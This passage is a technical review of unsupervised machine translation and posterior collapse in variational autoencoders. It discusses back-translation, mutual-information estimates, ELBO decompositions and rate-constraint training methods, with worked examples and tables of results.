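Dual learning with a weight of 0 differs from batch-by-batch back-translation only in that it also updates the model that produces the synthetic sentence, using a policy gradient. The extra update made almost no difference to translation quality, with BLEU scores within 0.3 points of each other in every direction. Back-translation took roughly 30% to 50% less time.

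Xu and colleagues take this as support for leaving out the policy gradient, which is sound practical advice. But the policy gradient had little effect even on the reconstruction loss it was meant to lower. The gradient estimate, which again came from beam search instead of random samples, may therefore have been too poor to test whether an accurate gradient would help.

They also conclude that the language-model reward is redundant. With a weight of 0.5, it raised BLEU by 0.2 to 0.4 points in five directions and lowered it by 0.04 in the sixth, while training took 19% to 41% longer. With a weight of 0.1, the effect was mixed, and in preliminary runs Xia and colleagues' original weight of 0.005 gave about the same results as a weight of zero. The reward is a poor use of computing time in these settings, but gains in five of six directions do little to support the conclusion that it is redundant.

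### Reading the mutual-information scores

To check the band in the same experiments, Xu and colleagues estimated mutual information for the Turkish and English models, because these had the fewest sentence pairs to keep their output dependent on the input. They used two test sets of about 3,000 sentences each. Because a translation has almost no probability given most other source sentences, they smoothed the average by making 20 noisy copies of every source sentence, dropping each word with probability 0.1 and moving words by up to three places.

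They report the estimate minus $\ln 3{,}000$, on a scale with three landmarks:

- −8.0 means that the translation reveals nothing about its source.
- 0 means that it identifies the source among the 3,000 sentences, but not which noisy copy the model translated.
- 3.0, which is $\ln 20$, means that it identifies the noisy copy as well.

The results, in ten-thousandths of a nat, were:

| Method | Turkish to English | English to Turkish |
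|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.47 | −2.28 |
| One round | −2.57 | −2.23 |
| Two rounds | −2.18 | −2.30 |
| Three rounds | −2.32 | −2.42 |
| Batch by batch | −1.51 | −1.82 |
| Dual learning, weight 0 | −1.50 | −1.80 |
| Dual learning, weight 0.5 | −1.44 | −1.77 |

Every score is within 0.0003 of zero. On the paper's scale, this means the translations almost always identify their source sentence but not the noisy copy, so none of these models ignores its input.

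The scores are suspiciously close to zero, though. A score of exactly zero would mean a translation was about as probable under the other noisy copies of its source as under the one it came from. If the other 19 copies each made it half as probable, the score would be 0.64, thousands of times further from zero than any in the table. The calculation probably pooled the copies of each sentence before comparing sentences. If so, zero is the highest possible score and all the models have reached it, so the table doesn't show whether the translations identify the noisy copy. The proof that such an estimate is a lower bound also requires independent comparison inputs, and copies of the same sentence aren't independent. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* points out that without independence, the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

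Can differences of 0.0001 rank the methods? If a single translation out of 3,000 is equally probable under two sources, the average falls by

$$\frac{\ln 2}{3{,}000} = 0.00023$$

which is about the size of the scores themselves. The whole gap between the best and worst scores is 0.00011, or half of one ambiguous sentence. The three batch-by-batch methods do score higher in both directions, so the pattern may not be pure chance. But it has no practical meaning, and it doesn't follow translation quality. Two rounds of back-translation gave the best Turkish-to-English system by 0.5 BLEU, with a lower mutual-information score than any of the batch-by-batch methods.

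The ceiling is also easy to reach. Identifying one sentence among 3,000 takes 11.6 bits (8 nats), while Bugliarello and colleagues found that a source sentence gave a system translating into English about 97 bits of information. A model could fail to use most of that information and still identify every source, for example from names and numbers. Even the Turkish baseline gained much more from the source than identification requires. Its validation perplexity into English was 22, against 79 for a language model, a gain of 1.27 nats per token. For a 20-token sentence, that is roughly 25 nats, three times the ceiling.

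Xu and colleagues conclude from these scores that the mutual-information constraint holds in practice. But they did not impose the constraint or set its limits, and any finite score falls within some pair of limits. The baseline, which had seen only sentence pairs, already scored as well as the models trained on monolingual text, so the pairs may have been enough to keep those models dependent on their input. They also did not train a collapsed model for comparison, which they could have attempted by removing the pairs or making them a very small share of the data. The experiments therefore show that these models depend on their input, but not that the monolingual objective would have made them ignore it or that the constraint would have prevented this.

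### Back-translation with large language models

Bathla and colleagues come closer to that comparison, since they did reduce the number of pairs. Their back-translation system scored 23.1 into Odia on XCOMET-XXL with no pairs, 57.7 with 100 and 66.3 with 1,000, so the first 100 pairs produced most of the gain. The low score without pairs doesn't show that the system ignored its input.

They also tested what happens when the model learns from the Odia and English text without any source attached. In continued pretraining, the model first trains on the monolingual sentences as a plain language model and then on the 1,000 pairs. Into the less-resourced language, this helped less than back-translation:

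| Training | Into Odia | Into Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs only | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| Continued pretraining, then pairs | 58.7 | 46.5 |
| Back-translation with sampling | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| Back-translation with beam search | 72.6 | 67.2 |
| 10,000 pairs only | 64.3 | 57.4 |

Continued pretraining teaches $p(y)$, and much of the gain in translation into Odia evidently came from the model writing better Odia. Back-translation uses the same sentences but also trains the model to produce them from an input. For translation into English, where the model was already fluent, the result depended on decoding. With sampling, continued pretraining beat back-translation by 2.4 points for Odia and 4.5 for Swahili, but with beam search back-translation scored higher on the same tests.

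Across five less-resourced languages and two base models, back-translation with sampling improved scores for translation out of English by 16% to 173% over training on the pairs alone, with a median of 44%. For translation into English, the median gain was 7%, and the score fell for Sanskrit with the Qwen model. In a blind comparison of 110 translations into Odia and 110 into Sanskrit, all three annotators ranked back-translation above training on 10,000 pairs.

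The method blocks the gradient through the synthetic sentence, as earlier back-translation did. Researchers have also continued to use reinforcement learning on round-trip translation. Bathla and colleagues describe a 2026 system by Attia and Aji that learns to reconstruct English without paired sentences, although it starts from a translation model already trained on large parallel corpora.

Their failed run, in which the model trained on its own translations and ended up writing mostly English instead of Odia, also shows that a quality score can rise despite a serious failure. That output scored between 29.6 and 42.3 on XCOMET-XXL, higher than the untrained model's output. The researchers discarded these scores because the metric doesn't check which language a translation is in. A mutual-information estimate wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem either, because about 22% of the outputs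 were copies of the English source, and a copy carries all the information in its input.

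## Posterior collapse in latent-variable models

Variational autoencoders generate data from an unobserved variable. After training, their output often does not depend on that variable at all, a failure known as posterior collapse. This is the same failure as a translation model ignoring its input, if we treat the missing source sentence as the unobserved variable, but researchers have studied its causes far more closely in variational autoencoders.

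### The variational autoencoder and its objective

A latent-variable model generates a data item $y$ by drawing a value $z$ of the latent variable from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and then drawing $y$ from $p_\theta(y|z)$. A network called the decoder computes $p_\theta(y|z)$. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, which makes $z$ a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In a model of sentences, $z$ is meant to capture global properties, such as topic or style, and the decoder is meant to fill in the words.

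Training should raise $\log p_\theta(y)$, but this means averaging over every possible $z$. It would help to know which values of $z$ probably lie behind a given $y$. Bayes' rule gives their distribution, the posterior:

$$p_\theta(z|y) = \frac{p(z)\,p_\theta(y|z)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

The denominator is the same impractical average, so a variational autoencoder trains a second network, the encoder $q_\phi(z|y)$, to approximate the posterior. Both networks maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

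$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \log p_\theta(y) - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|y) \,\|\, p_\theta(z|y)\big)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds $\log p_\theta(y)$, and the two are equal when the encoder matches the posterior exactly. Substituting Bayes' rule turns this into a form that a computer can estimate from one sampled $z$ per example:

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|y) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

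The first term measures reconstruction, which is how probable the decoder makes $y$ given a $z$ drawn from the encoder's distribution for $y$. The second, usually called the KL term, measures how far that distribution is from the prior.

### Collapse as an optimum

Suppose the decoder does not use $z$, so that $p_\theta(y|z) = p_\theta(y)$. The reconstruction term is then $\log p_\theta(y)$ whatever the encoder does. The encoder can bring the KL term to zero by returning the prior for every $y$. The prior is also the correct posterior, because $y$ and $z are independent under this model, so the bound is exact. If the decoder also matches the real distribution of the data, the average ELBO is $-H(p)$, and no model can do better. Proposition 1 implies that an autoregressive decoder can reach this optimum for any distribution of text.

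A model that uses its latent variable can reach the same score. Let the data be "ja" and "nein" in equal numbers and let $z$ be a fair coin. The decoder produces "ja" with probability $a$ after heads and "nein" with probability $a$ after tails. If the encoder matches the posterior exactly, the two terms of the ELBO are:

| $a$ | Reconstruction | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |
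| 0.9 | −0.469 bits | 0.531 bits | −1 bit |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | −1 bit |

Using the coin improves the reconstruction term but increases the KL penalty by the same amount. Melis and colleagues call this underspecification and trace it to the marginal likelihood, which the ELBO approximates. Models with the same marginal likelihood can have very different posteriors, and maximising the ELBO does not select between them.

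### What the KL term measures

A low KL term is the usual sign of collapse, but it measures two things at once. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, restates a decomposition by Hoffman and Johnson from 2016 that separates them. Let $q_\phi(z)$ be the encoder's distribution averaged over the data. For any $z$ and $y$,

$$\log \frac{q_\phi(z|y)}{p(z)} = \log \frac{q_\phi(z|y)}{q_\phi(z)} + \log \frac{q_\phi(z)}{p(z)}$$

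and averaging over the data and the encoder's samples gives

$$\text{average KL term} = I_{q_\phi}(Y;Z) + D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first part is the mutual information between the data and the encoder's samples, and the second is the mismatch between the averaged posterior and the prior. Training penalises their sum, so it discourages mutual information as well as mismatch.

The average KL term is an upper bound on the encoder's mutual information, so an average of zero means zero mutual information. The reverse doesn't hold. If an encoder returns a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 for every input, its KL term is 0.5 nats in each dimension, although its samples carry no information about the input.

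The estimate also describes the encoder, which may differ from the model's true posterior. Melis and colleagues report that encoders tend to be too confident, which makes the estimate too high. For objectives that use several samples of $z$ per example, they found that it could be far too high or far too low.

Collapse is often partial. The latent variable typically has tens or hundreds of dimensions, and some can stop carrying information while others remain active. A common test counts a dimension as active if the variance of its encoder mean across the data is above 0.01. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, compared this test with one based on entropy. They trained 180 models on images, and 96 had a clear split between active and collapsed dimensions. The two tests disagreed on 52 of about 5,900 dimensions, less than 1%.

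However, they also found that collapsed dimensions could still reveal the class of an image, once rescaled. The encoder's mean for such a dimension varies very little, but the variation isn't random. A classifier that reads the mean directly can use it, while the decoder receives the mean plus noise. With noise of variance 1 and a mean that varies by less than 0.01, their bound puts the information that gets through at

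$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 0.01) \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

Finding information in an encoder therefore doesn't show that the output depends on it. For example, a translation model's encoder could represent the source sentence well while its decoder ignores that representation.

### Collapse in models of text

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) gave the classic demonstration in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They built a variational autoencoder for sentences from two recurrent networks, with a decoder that predicted each word from the previous words and $z$. Almost every straightforward training run ended with a KL term of zero and a decoder that worked as an ordinary language model.

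They got the model to use $z$ with two adjustments to training: raising the weight of the KL term gradually from zero, and hiding some of the previous words from the decoder. They then compared it with a plain language model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They also tested a version in which the decoder saw none of the previous words. The costs below are in nats per test sentence, and lower is better:

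| | Language model | Autoencoder, total | Of which KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder sees previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Decoder sees no previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

When the decoder could see the previous words, the latent variable $z$ added a KL term of 2 nats and reduced the reconstruction loss by only 1, so using it raised the total loss. When the decoder couldn't see them, the KL term was 15 nats and the reconstruction loss fell by 25. The autoencoder's totals are upper bounds on its true negative log-likelihood, which puts it at a slight disadvantage. Still, using $z$ lowered the total loss only when the decoder had no other way to get the information in it.

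A collapsed text model can also look worse than it is. In *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018), a variational autoencoder trained without the gradual weighting collapsed, and different values of $z$ produced nearly identical sentences. A collapsed decoder that always picks the most probable words would do this, because its choices no longer depend on $z$. Sampling the words at random could restore variety without making $z$ any more useful.

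### The coding argument

Underspecification explains why a model can collapse, but not why collapse was so common in these experiments. If the informative and collapsed solutions score equally well on the objective, something else must favour collapse. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016), Chen, Kingma and colleagues argue that any inaccuracy in the encoder is enough to do so.

Their argument treats the model as a way of compressing data, in which a more probable message takes fewer bits:

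1. To send $y$, the sender uses the encoder to pick a $z$ and transmits it at a cost of $-\log p(z)$.
2. The sender then transmits $y$ given $z$, at a cost of $-\log p_\theta(y|z)$.
3. The sender was free to choose among several suitable values of $z$, and that choice can itself carry part of another message. The receiver, who has the same encoder, can recover it. This refunds $-\log q_\phi(z|y)$ on average, and gives the method its name, bits-back coding.

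The expected net cost is exactly the negative of the ELBO. It satisfies

$$\text{average cost} \ge H(p) + \text{average of } D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|y) \,\|\, p_\theta(z|y)\big)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the expected length of an optimal code. The divergence adds to this length when the encoder doesn't match the posterior. A decoder that models the data without using the latent variable avoids the extra length, because its posterior equals the prior, which an encoder can match easily.

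In the coin example, suppose the decoder has $a = 0.9$ but the encoder picks the right side of the coin only 80% of the time. Sending $z$ takes 1 bit, sending $y$ takes 0.786 bits, and 0.722 bits are recovered, for a total of 1.064 bits. The collapsed model uses 1 bit for $z$ and 1 bit for $y$ and recovers 1 bit, for a total of 1 bit. So any mismatch between the encoder and decoder breaks the tie in favour of collapse.

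The inequality is proved, but Chen and colleagues state only as a belief that practical encoders will always leave some mismatch. The posterior may have a shape that the encoder's family of distributions, usually Gaussians, can't represent. One network also has to produce the right distribution for every $y$, and training may stop before it does. If the decoder can't model the data alone, using $z$ can still improve the objective by more than the mismatch lowers it, as it did for Bowman and colleagues' decoder without previous words. Chen and colleagues conclude that $z$ will encode only what the decoder can't model by itself. They therefore design image decoders that condition only on nearby pixels, so that the decoder models texture and $z$ has to encode global shape.

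### An encoder that lags behind

The mismatch between the encoder's approximate posterior and the model's true posterior is likely to be largest early in training. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), He et al. found that the encoder initially lags behind the true posterior, which changes whenever the decoder does. The decoder then receives poor values of $z$ and learns to ignore them.

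The coin example shows how this can happen. If the encoder is right with probability $b$, the ELBO is −1 bit minus the divergence between a coin with bias $b$ and one with bias $a$. If training starts with a useful decoder ($a = 0.9$) and an encoder that guesses ($b = 0.5$), $a$ and $b$ move towards each other. They meet near 0.9 if the encoder learns much faster, and the model uses its latent variable, but if the decoder learns much faster, they meet near 0.5 and the model ignores it.

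*A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) summarises the evidence from He and colleagues' experiments. They distinguished collapse of the encoder, where $q_\phi(z|y)$ equals the prior, from collapse of the model, where the true posterior equals the prior. The encoder always collapsed long before the model, so for a time $y$ still depended on $z$ but the encoder didn't reflect this. Giving the encoder extra updates before each decoder update prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the encoder's lag contributed to it.

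These causes reinforce each other. A poor encoder makes the samples of $z$ less useful and the gradient noisier, and a noisy gradient makes it harder to improve the encoder. Melis and colleagues point out that collapse ends both problems, since it removes the noise from sampling $z$ and makes the bound exact.

### Whether the ELBO is to blame

Many researchers blamed the collapse on the KL term because it pulls the encoder towards the prior. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) tested this explanation on a model whose decoder multiplies $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. This model is probabilistic principal component analysis, and its exact likelihood has a closed form.

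A column of zeros in $W$ means that the model ignores one dimension of $z$. Lucas and colleagues show that such solutions can be stable local maxima of the exact likelihood, with no encoder or ELBO involved. They also prove that, in the linear case, the ELBO adds no local maxima. Training can escape any extra stationary point, because a small rotation of $W$'s columns keeps the likelihood the same and lets the encoder fit better.

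Whether this model ignores $z$ depends on its noise variance. For two-dimensional data with variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, the best model with a single latent dimension has noise variance 1 and uses $z$ to supply the remaining variance of 3 in the first direction, which gives 1 bit of mutual information. If the noise variance is fixed at 5, which exceeds the variance of the data in both directions, the best model ignores $z$. If training can adjust the noise variance, the collapsed solution is no longer stable. Even with its best noise variance, 2.5, it is 0.22 nats per data point worse than the model with noise variance 1.

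Collapse in this linear model therefore differs from collapse in a text model. Noise that is equal in all directions can't reproduce data that vary more in one direction than another, so ignoring $z$ lowers the likelihood. An autoregressive decoder can ignore $z$ without lowering it. The linear result shows that collapse doesn't require a powerful decoder or an inaccurate encoder, but it doesn't rule out either as a cause in models that have one.

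Lucas and colleagues also report that deep models trained with a gradually increasing KL weight typically collapsed again once the weight reached its normal value. The encoder had already had time to learn by then, so a lag early in training can't fully explain the collapse in those models.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, attribute posterior collapse to the model and the data. They call a latent variable non-identifiable if the probability of the data is the same for every value of $z$, and prove that the posterior collapses if and only if this holds. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is proportional to $p(z)\,p_\theta(y|z)$ and so equals $p(z)$ exactly when $p_\theta(y|z)$ doesn't vary with $z$.

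One example is a model with two clusters, fitted to 5,000 points drawn from two clusters. The latent variable indicates which cluster a point belongs to. In one solution, each fitted cluster matches a real one. In another, both fitted clusters match the whole dataset, so the latent variable carries no information about the point. With a flexible enough decoder, both solutions maximise the likelihood, so the objective does not favour the one that uses the latent variable.

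The theorem holds for exact inference, so a better encoder can't fix a collapsed model. But it nearly restates the definition of collapse, since $y$ is independent of $z$ exactly when $z$ is independent of $y$. It doesn't explain why training reaches the second solution rather than the first. Identifiability is also a weak requirement. In the coin example, the latent variable is identifiable at $a = 0.501$, where the mutual information is about three millionths of a bit.

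Collapse is not always a mistake. Wang and colleagues also fit the two-cluster model to data from a single cluster. Both fitted clusters then match the real one, and the posterior collapses because the latent variable has nothing to represent. Clapham and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their models with 10 latent dimensions used all of them, but one with 128 used only about 11.

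Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, sees posterior collapse as a modern form of a problem that psychologists have debated since the late 1920s. The problem is that test scores can't fully determine hidden factors such as general intelligence, even when the model relating them is known exactly. In the linear model Peeters analyses, this uncertainty disappears as the number of measurements grows to infinity. This supports treating collapse as a property of models rather than of training methods, but the analogy is loose because a posterior can be uncertain and still differ a great deal from the prior.

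### A threshold for collapse

Noise plays the same role in some nonlinear models as in the linear one. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied deep networks whose decoder adds independent Gaussian noise of a fixed variance to each part of the output. They found that the collapsed solution is stable, meaning that every small change to the encoder and decoder lowers the ELBO, when the noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. The linear model has the same threshold because only the linear part of a change matters near the collapsed solution.

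They tested the prediction in three settings:

- On 256,000 artificial data points with a largest variance of 1, the KL term fell to zero as the noise variance reached 1.
- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that they reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, the predicted threshold was 23.78, and the KL term reached zero at about that value.
- On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they fixed the noise variance at 1 and raised the weight on the KL term instead, which has an equivalent effect. The predicted threshold was a weight of 22.15, and a convolutional network collapsed there too.

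Li and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron. They mention a discontinuity in the KL term in their abstract, but in the curve they fitted to the artificial data, the term falls continuously to zero and only its derivatives are discontinuous.

The proof treats the data as Gaussian and covers only small changes around the collapsed solution, though the experiments suggest that the threshold holds more widely. The proof can't explain collapse in text models, whose decoders condition each word on the previous ones and have no noise variance to set.

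Demisse's account covers autoregressive decoders. For one latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives $\mu$ plus noise of size $\sigma$. The KL term pushes $\sigma$ towards 1, its value under the prior, with a force of $1/\sigma - \sigma$. The reconstruction term normally pushes $\sigma$ down, since less noise helps the decoder. Both forces weaken as $\sigma$ approaches 1. If the reconstruction force weakens faster, the KL force is stronger beyond some point and the dimension collapses.

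Demisse argues that the reconstruction force fades especially fast with autoregressive decoders, because they can rely on context instead of $z$. The main evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 512 latent dimensions. With a decoder that treated pixels as independent, 173 dimensions collapsed. With PixelCNN, a decoder that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, 378 did. This result is consistent with both the theory and the coding argument, and doesn't distinguish between them.

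The same experiment compares the PixelCNN model with a modified version in which no dimension collapsed. The standard model scored 3.518 bits per dimension and the modified one 3.494, where lower is better. Demisse concludes that collapse can't be detected from this score. The coin example shows that this is correct, but the comparison is not a fair test of it. The modified method gives the decoder less noise than the KL term is calculated for, so the KL term undercounts the information the decoder receives and the score is no longer a true bound on the likelihood.

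### The source sentence as a latent variable

Now let the latent variable be the missing English sentence $x$. The prior is $q(x)$, the distribution of real English, and the decoder is the translation model $p_\theta(y|x)$. The posterior is the probability that each English sentence lies behind a given German one:

$$p_\theta(x|y) = \frac{q(x)\,p_\theta(y|x)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

If the translation model ignores its input, then $p_\theta(y|x) = p_\theta(y)$. These terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so the posterior collapses to $p_\theta(x|y) = q(x)$. The converse also holds, so a translation model ignores its input if and only if its posterior over source sentences has collapsed.

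The reverse model $q_\phi(x|y)$ plays the part of the encoder. The reconstruction term, averaged over real German, is then the $J_1$ of dual reconstruction, the score for translating German into English and recovering the original. The average ELBO is therefore

$$J_1 - I_{q_\phi} - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(x) \,\|\, q(x)\big)$$

where the last two terms are Hoffman and Johnson's decomposition of the KL term. Earlier, $J_1$ came out as $I_{q_\phi} - H(p)$ minus a divergence. Substituting this makes the mutual information cancel:

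$$\text{average ELBO} = -H(p) - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(x|y)\,p(y) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x)\,q_\phi(x)\big) - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(x) \,\|\, q(x)\big)$$

Dual reconstruction rewards information about the source. The ELBO also rewards it but subtracts an equal amount, which leaves only two penalties, one for a forward model that isn't the inverse of the reverse model and one for unrealistic English. Both penalties are zero when the two models ignore their inputs and match the real frequencies.

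Back-translation trains the forward model on $J_1$ alone. The forward model still gets the same update as a variational autoencoder's decoder, because the KL term contains none of its parameters. But a variational autoencoder also passes the reconstruction gradient back through $z$ to the encoder, which is possible because $z$ is $\mu$ plus scaled noise. Back-translation blocks this gradient, so the reverse model is neither rewarded nor penalised for carrying information. The coding argument applies to training on the ELBO, so it doesn't apply directly to back-translation.

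Translation also differs from an ordinary variational autoencoder in what the latent variable means. In the autoencoder, $z$ has only the meaning that training gives it. Rotating all the values of $z$ and adjusting the decoder to match leaves a linear model exactly as good as before. The equivalent change in translation, swapping "yes" and "no", gives the wrong translation. Avoiding collapse may be enough to make $z$ a useful summary of the data, but a translation model also has to match each German sentence to the right English one.

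Real English supplies some information that an invented prior, such as a standard Gaussian, lacks. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so it provides no basis for choosing one rotation over another. English sentences differ in frequency, and these differences can rule out some wrong translations, but they can't rule out a model that ignores its input.

Sentence pairs can rule out both, but ordinary variational autoencoders have no such data because nobody has observed the right $z$ for an image. This may be why collapse became a central problem for these models, while Xu and colleagues, who trained on pairs throughout, found no sign of it.

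### Representation collapse and mode collapse

Two other failures have similar names. Representation collapse occurs when an encoder gives every input the same vector, which can happen if training only rewards it for giving similar vectors to two versions of the same image. Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data. A translation model that ignores its input need not do either. Its encoder can represent each English sentence differently, and the model can produce German as varied as real German text, even though the German is unrelated to the English. Conversely, a model that translates every greeting as "Guten Tag" and every farewell as "Auf Wiedersehen" has lost most of the variety of German, but its output still depends on its input.

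## Training methods that hold mutual information at a chosen level

Xu and colleagues state the mutual-information band as a condition on models but do not give a way to train a model that meets it. Researchers on variational autoencoders have worked on a similar problem for longer, because their text models often collapse without a countermeasure. Most of their methods act on two quantities that training already computes.

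### A bound from each side

Ordinary training minimises the negative ELBO, which is the sum of the distortion $D$ and the rate $R$. The distortion is the average of $-\log p_\theta(y|z)$, the error in reconstructing the data from the encoder's samples. The rate is the average KL term.

The rate is an upper bound on the mutual information between the data and the encoder's samples. A lower bound comes from a result that Barber and Agakov published in 2003. Take any two variables $X$ and $Y$, and any model $r(x|y)$ that tries to recover $X$ from $Y$. If $p(x|y)$ is the true conditional distribution, then

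$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(X) + \mathbb{E} \log p(x|y)$$

Putting $r$ in place of $p$ can only lower the average, because the difference is a divergence:

$$\mathbb{E} \log p(x|y) - \mathbb{E} \log r(x|y) = \mathbb{E}_y\, D_{KL}\big(p(x|y) \,\|\, r(x|y)\big) \ge 0$$

Hence

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E} \log r(x|y)$$

If recovering $X$ from $Y$ costs less than describing $X$ from scratch, $Y$ must carry at least the difference.

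In a variational autoencoder, the decoder recovers $y$ from $z$, so the lower bound is $H(p) - D$. Together the two bounds give

$$H(p) - D \;\le\; I_{q_\phi}(Y;Z) \;\le\; R$$

In principle, keeping $R$ below $I_{max}$ and $D$ below $H(p) - I_{min}$ holds the mutual information between $I_{min}$ and $I_{max}$. The first condition is easy to check, but the second requires the entropy of the data. Nobody knows this entropy for natural language, and a language model's loss gives only an upper bound on it. Most methods therefore try to set the minimum through the rate as well, but a high rate doesn't guarantee high mutual information because it can also come from mismatch with the prior.

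### What back-translation raises

The same lower bound applies to translation, with the reverse model recovering the English from the forward model's German:

$$I_{p_\theta} \ge H(q) + J_2$$

Here $J_2$ is the half of the dual reconstruction objective that starts from English. The other half bounds the reverse model's mutual information in the same way. So improving reconstruction raises a lower bound on mutual information.

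There are two ways to raise it. In the two-word example, start with a forward model that is right 90% of the time and a reverse model that is right 60% of the time:

| Forward model right | Reverse model right | Lower bound | Forward model's mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.205 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 95% | 90% | 0.690 bits | 0.714 bits |

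Between the first row and the second, the reverse model learns from the forward model's translations. The lower bound rises to equal the mutual information, which stays the same. Between the second row and the third, the forward model changes so that its translations are easier to recover, which raises the mutual information. Barber and Agakov's method alternates between these two steps. Back-translation takes only the first step, because it blocks the gradient needed for the second. It therefore raises the lower bound, but raises the mutual information only through something outside that gradient, such as greedy decoding.

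The guaranteed minimum can also be too low to be informative. Xu and colleagues' 800,000 English sentences have an entropy of at most 13.6 nats. At their Turkish-to-English model's perplexity of 22, the reconstruction loss for a 20-token sentence is about 62 nats, so the bound is far below zero. The loss is this high because the model spreads its probability over all plausible English, not just the sentences in the corpus. A negative bound doesn't affect training, because $H(q)$ is a constant and has no gradient.

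### Weights, floors and targets

The main methods for variational autoencoders differ in how firmly they fix the level of information:

| Method | Training minimises | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight | $D + \beta R$ | a preference |
| Free bits | $D + \max(r, R)$ | a floor without enforcement |
| Soft free bits | $D + \beta R$, adjusting $\beta$ in steps to keep $R$ near $r$ | a target |
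| Minimum desired rate | $D + R + u(r - R)$, adjusting $u$ | a floor, usually a target in practice |
| Added mutual-information term | $D + R - \alpha I_{q_\phi}$ | a preference |
| Restricted decoder | $D + R$ | a floor that depends on the decoder's structure |

A KL weight below 1 reduces the penalty on information but doesn't set how much the model uses. In the example with a fair coin as the latent variable, the ELBO is −1 bit at every level of mutual information $I$. When the encoder matches the posterior, the objective with KL weight $\beta$ is $-1 + (1-\beta)I$. Maximising it drives $I$ to its maximum of 1 bit if the weight is below 1 and to zero if the weight is above 1, so no weight selects an intermediate level such as 0.531 bits. In real models, the penalty for each additional bit usually grows relative to the improvement in reconstruction, so a weight does lead to an intermediate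 level, but that level can only be found by trial and error. Annealing gradually raises the weight to 1, which removes the added preference for information by the end.

A low KL weight also distorts the encoder. For a given decoder, the best encoder under weight $\beta$ is proportional to $p(z)\,p_\theta(y|z)^{1/\beta}$, which is sharper than the true posterior when $\beta$ is below 1. If the decoder is right 90% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best encoder picks the right side of the coin 98.8% of the time. Its KL term is then 0.905 bits, while the model's mutual information is 0.531 bits.

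Free bits exempt the first $r$ nats from the penalty. Below $r$, the KL term has no gradient, and only the reconstruction term can raise the rate. If the decoder already ignores $z$, the reconstruction term gives the encoder no gradient either, so a collapsed model can stay collapsed. Above $r$, the KL gradient jumps to full strength, which can disturb training.

Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, proposed the minimum desired rate to avoid the jump. They maximise the ELBO subject to $R \ge r$ by means of a Lagrange multiplier $u$, a price on falling short of the minimum. The model takes gradient steps to minimise

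$$D + (1-u)R + ur$$

while the multiplier follows

$$u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; u + \rho\,(r - R)\big)$$

with a step size $\rho$. When the rate is too low, $u$ grows and the effective KL weight $1-u$ falls. If $u$ passes 1, training rewards a higher rate. When the rate is above $r$, the price falls again. (The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would strengthen the KL penalty just when the rate is too low.) The constraint is formally a floor. But the imperfections that cause collapse keep pulling the rate down, so it tends to settle at $r$.

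Another option is to choose distributions that prevent a low rate. If the prior has several peaks and the encoder can only return a single Gaussian, the KL term can't reach zero. With such a prior and no rate constraint, Pelsmaeker and Aziz's model had a rate of about 2.5 nats. This choice of distributions guarantees a minimum rate, but it doesn't force the decoder to use $z$.

### A comparison on the same text

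Pelsmaeker and Aziz compared these methods on the Penn Treebank with the same recurrent networks. To choose the settings for each method, they ran 25 complete training runs, and they then trained five models with the best ones. The results on validation text, with rate and distortion in nats per sentence, were:

| Method | Rate | Distortion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no latent variable | – | – | 107.1 |
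| Ordinary ELBO | 0.0 | 118.4 | 105.7 |
| Hiding previous words, less and less often | 0.0 | 117.6 | 102.5 |
| Annealing the KL weight | 3.3 | 115.3 | 103.7 |
| KL weight of 0.66 | 5.3 | 113.0 | 101.7 |
| Free bits, $r = 5$ | 5.0 | 113.3 | 101.9 |
| Soft free bits, $r = 6.46$ | 6.4 | 112.0 | 101.0 |
| Minimum desired rate, $r = 5$ | 5.0 | 113.5 | 102.1 |
| KL weight of 0.7 and a penalty on mismatch with the prior | 4.3 | 113.5 | 100.8 |

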